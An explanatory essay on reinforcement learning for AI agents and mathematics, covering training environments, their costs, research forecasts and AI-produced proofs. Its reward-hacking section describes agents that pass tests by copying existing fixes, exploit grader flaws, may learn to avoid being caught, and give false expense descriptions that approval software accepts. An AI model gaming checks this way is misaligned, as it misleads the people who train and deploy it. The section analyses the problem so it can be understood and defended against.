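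This requires a model whose weights continue to change after release. Currently, updating a model on one new example at a time damages what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes this can be solved if each weight has its own learning rate and the network keeps gaining new, randomly initialised units. He hopes to get these ideas working together within a couple of years.

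Silver has taken a different path. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia, an investor in Silver's new company, promises an agent that learns without pre-training or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". Sutton considers purpose-built worlds too small. Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay together, agree that agents should learn from experience, but apparently disagree about where the experience should come from.

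The experiments with self-made problems support part of their case, because loops lasted longer when a program outside the model, such as Python or a proof checker, determined the result. But every model was first pre-trained on human text, so the experiments can't show whether experience alone would be enough. The largest model trained this way had 14 billion parameters, so they also can't show how the loops behave at the scale of the leading models. Physical experience would also arrive more slowly. Python can run a short program in a fraction of a second, while a motor may take months to wear out. If the most valuable lessons come that slowly, more computing power won't speed them up much.

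## Software agents trained in purpose-built environments

Absolute Zero's puzzles fit in a few lines of Python, and a program can check an answer almost instantly. Paid software work takes longer to check. A programmer reads a large body of existing code, runs it, changes several files and may learn only hours later whether the change worked. To train models for such work, laboratories put them in environments that imitate a workplace. The model acts as an agent in these environments. It uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, sees the result of each action, and gets a score at the end.

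Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI around the start of 2026, gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Many environments contain a code repository, which holds all the files behind a piece of software. Others are working copies of familiar products. In a copy of Airbnb, the agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A copied website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

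### From a bug report to a reward

Many repository tasks start with a bug that somebody has already fixed. Public software projects keep both the bug report and the fix, which often comes with tests. Suppose a calendar program used to crash on 29 February. Turning that bug into a training task, and then into a reward, takes five steps.

1. **Restore the old code.** Software installs the project as it stood just before the fix, in an isolated copy of an operating system.
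2. **Check the tests.** Three new tests should fail on the old code and pass once the programmer's fix is in place. Forty older tests should pass both times.
3. **Let the agent work.** The prompt describes the crash but not the fix. The agent searches the files, reproduces the crash, edits the code and runs the program again.
4. **Score the result.** The grader runs all 43 tests and gives a 1 if every test passes, and otherwise a 0.
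5. **Update the model.** GRPO compares the scores of several attempts, as it does with mathematics problems.

Two of eight attempts might pass every test, while three stop the crash but break an older feature and three never find the bug. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training therefore discourages the three attempts that stopped the crash as much as the three that never found the bug.

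Partial credit would separate near misses from other failures. If a near miss earned half a point, the advantages would be +1.44 for a success, +0.16 for a near miss and −1.12 for the rest. *Tev* (2026) uses rewards for progress on long tasks. But an agent may learn to collect the partial credit and never finish the task.

Tests also miss much of what makes code good. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, though some are better designed than others. A pass-or-fail grader gives every solution that passes the same reward.

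### The cost of long attempts

In *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes the training of several Qwen models, an agent could take up to 200 turns and work with up to 128,000 tokens of context. Comparing eight attempts at one task takes about a million tokens if each attempt fills the context. With the same number of tokens, a model could write a hundred mathematics answers of 10,000 tokens each, enough to compare eight answers on each of 12 problems.

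Longer attempts also make it harder to tell which actions contributed to the result, because a single score covers up to 200 turns. Averaging over many attempts helps, but a laboratory can run fewer of them when each one is long.

Long attempts can also slow training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. If each update had to wait for a four-hour attempt to finish, that many updates would take nearly five years. More chips would allow more attempts at once but wouldn't shorten any of them. *SWE-Universe* uses asynchronous training, in which agents can keep working while the software updates the model from finished attempts. But some of those attempts come from an older version of the model, so they are a less accurate guide to how to update the current one.

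Laboratories therefore choose tasks by how often the model succeeds at them. Several people told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, the first success takes 50 attempts on average. A task with no successes may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without help. One interviewee would still include some tasks with no successes, because they can become learnable as training progresses. The same interviewee would drop tasks once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

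### Published results from open models

Reports on openly released models and training methods show that this kind of training works, at least on tests that resemble the training tasks. In *SWE-Universe*, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters improved from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in several programming languages. The 42.0% is the highest point on the training curve, so it may slightly overstate the improvement. The same approach brought Qwen's flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, to 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

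*GLM-5* (2026) describes turning real bug reports and code changes from thousands of repositories into more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes RL for a coding agent across about 120,000 environments. This training raised the model's scores on two sets of software problems and also helped with other types of task. That transfer is better than the mixed results Cheng and colleagues found after training on mathematics alone, perhaps because agent tasks exercise more varied skills.

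Variety in training environments matters as well as quantity. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated small working applications, each with its own database, and compared agents trained on different numbers of them. Training on 10 environments made the agent much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. The project went on to build 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks.

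*Orchard* (2026) suggests that RL can help a small agent outperform the model that taught it. Its agent for operating websites has 4 billion parameters and trained on only 2,600 tasks, first by imitation and then with RL. It succeeded on an average of 68.4% of tasks across three benchmarks, substantially more than its 235-billion-parameter teacher. Yue and colleagues had argued that a model gains new ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher and not from RL. *Orchard* doesn't refute them, since the agent may have become more reliable at things it could already do. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants a cheap agent to fill in web forms.

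### The market in environments

According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories have outsourced much of the work of copying websites for these tasks because it is slow, routine engineering. The table shows the prices that Barber and Denain collected. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis and the computing figure from Mechanize, a company that sells environments.

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
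| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| The computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

A laboratory pays roughly four to five times as much for exclusive use. Training on a task can cost more than the task itself, so buying a cheap but faulty one can waste more money than it saves.

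Estimates of total spending on environments are rough. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, put Anthropic's spending with sellers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and growing quickly. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion at Mechanize's rate. The total of $2.2 billion would still be small compared with the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

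Investors are funding further growth. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026), and Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, 2026). Dataconomy reports that Mechanize has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000. Scale AI, an older data company, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

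Money alone doesn't produce good environments. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Others said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. For example, contractors may have a language model write the tasks for them.

*Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes Halluminate, a company that sells simulated financial work and whose customers include four of the top five closed-model American laboratories. It has nine employees and brings in tens of millions of dollars a year. In August 2026, the company tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. Agents left out required changes or relied on terms that later messages had replaced. Halluminate turns such failures into new training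 environments.

Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that its environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful for training. Wu sells these environments, but the need for harder tasks follows from how RL works, because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. At that pace, complexity grows by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. If the cost of building an environment rises in proportion, a laboratory must spend several times more each year to keep the same number of useful environments.

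### Greenblatt's case against a sudden jump

Because many environments were poor, some people in 2025 expected capabilities to improve sharply once laboratories acquired better ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

He agreed that better environments would matter, but he thought they had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included their effect. In his view, a steady trend consists of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without a supply of promising ideas, progress would slow. On this view, laboratories needed better environments to stay on the trend, and these improvements were no reason to expect faster progress.

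Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to other hoped-for gains. Laboratories often waste computing power on badly run training, but he thought fixing this was unlikely to gain them more than a factor of four, which he equated to about half a year of progress. He also expected spending on environments to grow for some time. He guessed that training on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000 in computing, and that a laboratory could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the task. Mechanize's figure of $2,400 is above that range, which strengthens his case for spending more.

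Greenblatt's argument explains why a promising new technique need not change a trend. It doesn't rule out that the next improvement will be larger than earlier ones, and he allowed for breakthroughs, which he thought had happened perhaps twice in 20 years. Extending the trend, he calculated that in three years AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

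That milestone may have arrived after about six months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) gave Greenblatt's revised view. He tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon on 1 March was between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He thought this was around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times. METR's figure for the best model at the time was about 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

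### Why easy checking helps twice

Greenblatt concluded that he had overlooked one of the two advantages of tasks whose results are easy to check. He had understood that easy checking helps during training, because the laboratory can reward good work. It also helps the finished agent, which can write its own tests, run them, see what fails and keep working until everything passes, so a bad decision along the way usually does little harm.

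An agent can complete longer tasks by fixing its mistakes as well as by avoiding them. An agent that catches and fixes 90% of its mistakes can complete a chain of steps about ten times as long as one that fixes none, and an agent that fixes 99% can complete one about a hundred times as long. If it fixed every mistake, it could work on tasks of any length. This is why Greenblatt expects the time horizon on such tasks to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. Fixing more mistakes can also make the horizon rise steeply even if the agent is still as likely to make a mistake at each step.

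He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. After one to two hours of his guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, the agents' software came close to or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The trials were informal, he didn't name the projects, and he judged the results himself. The results match other demonstrations he cites, including a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

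The agents made only a few days' to slightly over a week's progress on a research task that involved improving something people had already optimised well. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgment is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. He thinks the largest gap is between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only their trainers can check.

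Some of the gain may come from dividing the work among many agents rather than from RL. Work that is easy to check is often also easy to split into small pieces, so a large team of agents can do it even if none of them understands the whole. To the extent that this explains the gain, more RL would bring less improvement on work that is hard to divide.

### The odds of automated AI research

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. In August 2025, after RL had not produced any very large jumps, he cut this to about 15%. In April 2026 he raised it to about 26%.

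He attributed the increase partly to Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's recent coding models, which had all exceeded his expectations. He also expected training compute to grow substantially in 2026, probably mostly for pre-training, and saw that better software for organising agents' work could improve results on very large tasks. The success on checkable tasks also raised his opinion of RL. He did not credit better environments in particular, so his narrower claim from September 2025 could still be right even though progress exceeded his expectations.

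The increase was limited because little AI research is both cheap to check and possible without new ideas. Writing a fast version of a precisely described experiment meets both conditions, but much other research needs expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try. In later posts on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt gave a median date for full automation of late 2030 or early 2031 and a single best guess of mid-2029. The median is later because he thinks there is a real chance that automation takes much longer.

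He may have been too cautious about nearer-term effects. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he forecast that AI might make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's overall AI progress was already at about twice its historical rate.

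### Agents that build training tasks

If agents could build their own training environments, the supply would no longer depend on how many experts a laboratory can hire and supervise. Parts of this work are already automated. GLM-5's developers used language models to filter bug reports, software to set up the environments, and a separate system to generate tasks for command-line agents. *Agent World Model* generated whole applications. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) proposes a loop in which environments for coding agents evolve.

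Agents can also run the training. Turing Post describes an experiment in which agents made 1,338 attempts to improve a model, completing 5,111 training runs. They prepared data, launched the training and repaired failed runs. The models' average benchmark score rose from 10.4% to 23.0%. However, the agents usually chose a method at the start and then only adjusted its details, trying a different strategy in about 2% of cases.

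It is still a conjecture that these pieces will form a loop in which each generation of agents builds much better training for the next. The published examples show that generated environments can improve a model, but not that the improved model then builds better environments or that this continues for many rounds. In 2025, Greenblatt saw little sign that such a loop had accelerated progress. He guessed that building a high-quality new class of environment takes engineers a few days, and that agents would need to succeed 80% of the time on 24-hour tasks before they could do it mostly alone. He expected agents to reach this level in about three years, with AI giving people increasing help before then.

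Checking an environment may be the hardest part. In the calendar example, a real programmer's fix confirmed that the tests worked. When a model generates the program, the task and the tests, software can confirm that some solution passes, but not that the tests measure what the instructions require. R-Zero had a similar problem, with the model's labels becoming less accurate as its questions got harder. Greenblatt wrote in 2026 that he didn't know how much it would matter if a fairly large share of environments had serious flaws.

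In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt proposed using small AI research projects as environments. An agent might get eight H100 chips and be asked to reduce the time needed to train a model about as capable as GPT-2. Training error gives a clear score, and partial progress is visible, which is often not true of a mathematical proof. Greenblatt presumed laboratories were already doing some of this, and expected the skills to carry over fairly well to full-scale research.

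The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that such tasks would teach an agent to find a new way of thinking about a problem. His example was scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size and training. Finding them took careful thought about which experiments to run, and the benefit appeared only in much larger models. Greenblatt replied that machine learning has few deep ideas of this kind, and that progress depends more on good intuition about the details of experiments. The training experiment is consistent with both views, since the agents handled the details well enough to double the average score but rarely questioned the plan they had started with.

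### Reward hacking

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. An agent told to fix a bug may find the solution on the internet, or it can copy the programmer's fix from the repository if the later history is still there. Either way the tests pass, so training makes the behaviour more likely. The builders said closing such gaps takes many rounds of testing.

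Flaws in a grader become more serious as tasks get harder. Suppose one flaw lets an agent pass by cheating in 2% of its attempts, however hard the task is.

| Attempts that pass honestly | Attempts that pass by cheating | Share of rewards that go to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 80% |

The grading flaw has little effect on easy tasks. But when the agent succeeds honestly in only 2% of attempts, close to the minimum rate that laboratories look for, half of all rewards reinforce cheating. A laboratory that moves to harder tasks therefore needs better graders to get the same benefit from its RL compute.

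Training can also reinforce cheating. If one attempt in a group of eight passes honestly and three pass by cheating, all four get the same advantage, so three-quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. Once the agent cheats successfully every time, all eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the update is zero. The training score is then perfect, and further training on that task wastes compute.

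Measured rates of misbehaviour appear to have fallen, but are difficult to interpret. Barber and Denain report that models reward-hacked less at the time of their interviews than a year earlier. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI showed that several specific kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate in GPT-5.6 Sol to about zero in its successor, GPT-6 Astra. He worries that training against the misbehaviour a laboratory can detect may teach a model only to avoid being caught, which would also bring its measured rate near zero. He therefore wants independent researchers to test whether models behave equally well when cheating would go unnoticed.

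Detection is especially hard in long tasks. Greenblatt helped investigate a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Patel describes the incident as a hack and an example of reward hacking. The evidence included more than a thousand very long records from agents that had run for several days, far too much for people to read. The investigators relied on AI tools, which often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. A laboratory that uses a model to grade attempts of this length has the same problem, and its training will reinforce whatever the grader misses.

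Simulated office work introduces another kind of grader that agents can learn to fool. Import AI (2026) discusses a paper on models that learn to exploit the rules of institutions. A model rewarded for obeying rules can learn to satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. For example, an agent trained to get expense claims approved could learn which false descriptions the approval software accepts. It would receive full reward in the simulation, and the employer would discover the problem only after deploying it.

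## AI mathematics: reinforcement learning with a proof checker

An agent can pass a test suite or satisfy an approval form without doing the intended work, but a formal proof is much harder to fake. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any is invalid.

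A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, whereas an answer key requires somebody to know the answer already. The same reward therefore works for school exercises and for open problems. If RL can take a model beyond what people know, mathematics is a likely place for it to happen first.

### How AlphaProof trained

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which Julian Schrittwieser helped develop. It applies AlphaZero's method to the proof checker Lean. A position is a list of statements still to be proved, and a move is a proof step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program might write the numbers as 2m and 2n in one step and rewrite their sum as 2(m + n) in the next. After each step, Lean works out what remains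 to be proved, so the program can search ahead as AlphaZero does in Go.

The main obstacle was that people had written very little mathematics in Lean. The training loop dealt with this in four steps.

1. **Translate.** A version of Google's Gemini model turned about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *DeepMind’s latest*, a 2025 news report, this produced about 80 million formal statements.
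2. **Search.** A language model suggests proof steps, and AlphaZero's search explores them, looking for a proof or a disproof.
3. **Check.** Lean accepts or rejects the result.
4. **Train.** Each accepted proof reinforces the language model, which can then solve harder problems.

The translations contained many errors, but Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's lead developers, said in the same report that approximate translations can be useful in many ways. A mistranslated problem is often still a precise statement that the program can practise proving or disproving.

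Translation errors matter more when the goal is to solve a particular problem, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Lean also lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry" and continue, so a grader has to reject proofs that contain it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated seven theorems from two research papers into Lean, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way without using "sorry".

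A stock of problems, unlike self-play, may include problems too hard for the program to learn from. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof therefore generated variants of each contest problem and trained on the proofs it found until it could prove the original. In an interview summarised by Rute (2024), DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples of such variants, including proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

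AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get 4.5 hours to attempt three problems. AlphaProof showed that AlphaZero's reinforcement learning loop can work for proofs, but it needed a lot of extra training for each hard problem.

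### Olympiad gold without Lean

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, a gold-medal result. It worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained the model with new RL techniques on data that included theorem proving. The model also explored several solutions in parallel, and its developers gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

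An OpenAI model also solved five problems. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion among Lean users, Asher (2025) reports that OpenAI said the model used no tools and was not trained mainly for the Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three researchers spent two months on the final push, using RL methods intended to improve reasoning in many fields.

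Andy Jiang, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that a general method can still produce a specialised model, as AlphaGo Zero's method did for Go. Jiang expected OpenAI to start proving open conjectures in the following months if the approach extended easily to research. An OpenAI model contributed to such a proof about six months later.

OpenAI did not disclose how it graded proofs during training, but the Chinese company MiniMax has published more about a similar system, *MaxProof*. A trained verifier judges written proofs, and RL uses those judgments as rewards. The finished system searches through many candidate proofs and refines them. MiniMax's M3 model exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 Olympiad and the 2026 US competition. A trained grader can thus be good enough for problems at this level, even though models' judgments of their own answers failed in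 R-Zero.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. According to *LeanMarathon*, Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved four of them by itself in December 2025. In January 2026, Harmonic's system Aristotle turned a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro into a Lean proof of another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first recognised case of AI autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no known earlier solution.

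*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries in a community register of AI work on Erdős problems up to the end of June. Literature searches, translations into Lean and collaborations with people each outnumbered results from AI alone.

AI soon solved harder problems. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced ten more results on 1 August.

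On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. They also produced a version of the proof in Lean. The computer scientist Aaronson notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the work built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

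OpenAI released 372 more results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so roughly 9% yielded a result. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could have problems (quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

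The October results include a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better solutions than a standard method gives is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that apparently nobody understood the proof yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the proof bewildering to read but said it contains a completely new construction.

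Two more famous problems were solved in November. On the 20th, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages.

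*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The proofs concern two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate large permanents quickly. OpenAI's October results had included only a cubic lower bound on a related question.

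These counts depend on how many problems a laboratory tries, which ones it chooses and when it publishes. The increase from one problem in January to hundreds in October therefore doesn't measure a growth rate, even though it looks exponential.

### Training, thinking time and teams of agents

OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't mention RL. According to the account, the model had been in training since 28 August, training was continuing, and the agents switched to a newer version partway through the effort. Since OpenAI's earlier reasoning models relied on RL, this one probably did too, but outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed or whether Lean provided the rewards.

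OpenAI disclosed much more about the computation used after training. The table compares the Navier–Stokes proof with an easier result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and with the average October result. Its last row comes from Leech and colleagues, who estimated the number of tokens very roughly.

| Result | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not disclosed |
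| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | about 130 billion |
| Average October result | usually 1 | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | 1 to 20 million |

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the October results. The Navier–Stokes effort used 6,500 to 130,000 times as many tokens as one of these results. Most of the October results therefore needed only a strong model and a few hours of computing, not a large team. We don't know whether one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes.

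Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents, describes such teams in an interview with Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026) as a way to do more thinking without waiting years for one agent to finish. A team uses computation less efficiently than a single agent, which has access to all of its own reasoning. Brown also says the science of running agents on this scale is still poor.

Large teams are also expensive. Aaronson puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes result at $15 million or more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives would say only "millions of dollars". Leech and colleagues estimate that an October result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, less than Aaronson's figure for Navier–Stokes alone.

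Lean can identify one correct proof among thousands of failures, which makes this kind of search worthwhile. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one proof 99% of the time. In fields without a reliable checker, the correct answer might go unnoticed. A laboratory searching for proofs can therefore benefit from the rare successes that pass@k counts and that RL sometimes removes.

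OpenAI's researchers also directed the search. They chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium Prize problems, and assigned some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof. After the agents solved the Euler problem, the researchers added that solution to the prompts for Navier–Stokes. They later used another AI system to share the best ideas between groups. AlphaProof had also used easier variants of a hard problem, but generated them itself.

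Alpöge played a similar part in the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

RL-trained models may have made some of their gains on older benchmarks by memorising answers, but they can't have memorised solutions to these problems, which were open. They may still have found the necessary ideas in their pre-training data and combined them. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) observed in August that some AI results completed the "last mile" after deep recent work by people. Litt also noted that laboratories kept reproducing each other's results, which suggests that similar models become able to solve the same problems at about the same time. The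 new construction in the Unique Games proof is harder to explain as the last step of earlier work, but it doesn't show whether the ability to find it came from pre-training or RL.

### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will soon follow the same path. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that progress in mathematics was a major reason for expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The argument runs roughly as follows:

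1. AI is already very good at well-defined problems whose solutions software can check.
2. It solves them through persistence and by connecting ideas from many fields, often without new theory.
3. Progress in AI has come largely from the same kind of work, because laboratories care more about whether a method improves a model than about why it does.
4. AI should therefore be able to produce many of the improvements that AI researchers now look for.

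Patel thinks this ability is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and many conjectures matter mainly because working on them may lead to new theories. But an AI lab that finds a cheaper way to train a model benefits immediately, even if nobody can explain why it works.

The main example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on any part of a long text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent search through known ideas might have found it.

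The example is weaker than it looks because we now know which combination of ideas succeeded. In 2015, the same search would have found many other designs that seemed just as promising. Researchers would have had to train models to find out which designs worked, and the transformer's greatest advantages appeared only at large scale.

In August, Patel doubted that training on small research projects would teach agents to find new ways of thinking. The November essay largely avoids that doubt by arguing that AI progress rarely requires new ways of thinking.

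### Ord on asking the right questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord argues that proof is only one part of mathematics. Ord compares automating proof to automating calculation, which once took up about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives. Machines took over the arithmetic, and mathematicians moved on to other work. Ord thinks they could now concentrate on finding important questions and founding new fields.

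A machine that could prove anything would still need a way to choose what to prove. If a statement has 80 characters, each chosen from 50 symbols, there are about 10^136 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Most are meaningless, but even the meaningful ones are too numerous for a program to consider one by one. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while considering very few of the others.

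Ord also measures a question's contribution in bits. If a theorem takes 400 bits to state, the corresponding yes-or-no question already contains 399 of them, and the answer supplies only one. This shows how much choice goes into a question, but it is a poor measure of the effort needed to answer it, since the answer to the Riemann hypothesis is also a single bit and took 167 years to find.

Ord's stronger argument is about training. Researchers can use Lean to reward correct proofs, but they have no comparable way to score questions. They also lack benchmarks and good training data for the skill of asking good ones. Ord doubts that models have this skill unless they picked it up during pre-training or while learning to prove theorems, and considers the evidence very limited either way.

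Ord thinks new fields matter even more. Probability theory, for example, let people ask questions they previously had no words for. Within an established field, mathematicians tend to prove the most profound and accessible theorems in the first few decades, and returns then diminish until someone opens another field. If this is right, AI could quickly work through today's important conjectures and then slow down, much as an RL run levels off on a fixed set of problems.

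Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, without showing that it could ask deep questions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI needs that ability to produce important results. It doesn't conflict with Ord, who already expected AI to prove important theorems when the essay was published, two weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement. People had posed the problem, and the Institute had chosen it as one of seven worth a prize.

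They disagree more about the implications for AI research, which already has some good questions. For example, the question of how to train an equally capable model with less computation will stay useful for years, and a laboratory can measure the answer. But Ord compares finding mathematical questions to forming hypotheses in science, and AI researchers still have to decide which of countless possible changes to test, a choice that a proof checker can't help with.

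### Where experiments differ from proofs

Testing an idea in AI research usually costs much more than checking a proof. In the ScaleRL study of RL recipes, the longer comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours per run. At about $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one run would cost $32,000. That is 32 to 320 times the cost of an average October result in mathematics. Many useful experiments are far smaller, so agents can try plenty of ideas, but they can't test thousands at the scale that matters most.

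The results are also noisy. Suppose a new recipe improves a model's score by one point, and scores from repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of one point. It would take about eight runs each of the old and new recipes for the improvement to be twice its standard error. At ScaleRL's prices, those 16 runs would cost about $512,000. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many runs.

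Persistent search can make this worse. If agents test 1,000 ideas, of which ten work, and the test wrongly approves 5% of the useless ones, about 50 bad ideas will pass. Even if all ten good ideas pass too, five out of six apparent discoveries will be flukes. Repeating the test on those 60 ideas would leave only two or three of the bad ones, so noise means the search requires more testing, but doesn't make it impossible. Lean doesn't need repeat tests, because it doesn't approve invalid proofs by chance.

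A proof also holds in every case its statement covers, but a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, for example, more precise arithmetic clearly helped only the larger model, so an agent that tested only the smaller model would probably have discarded a useful idea.

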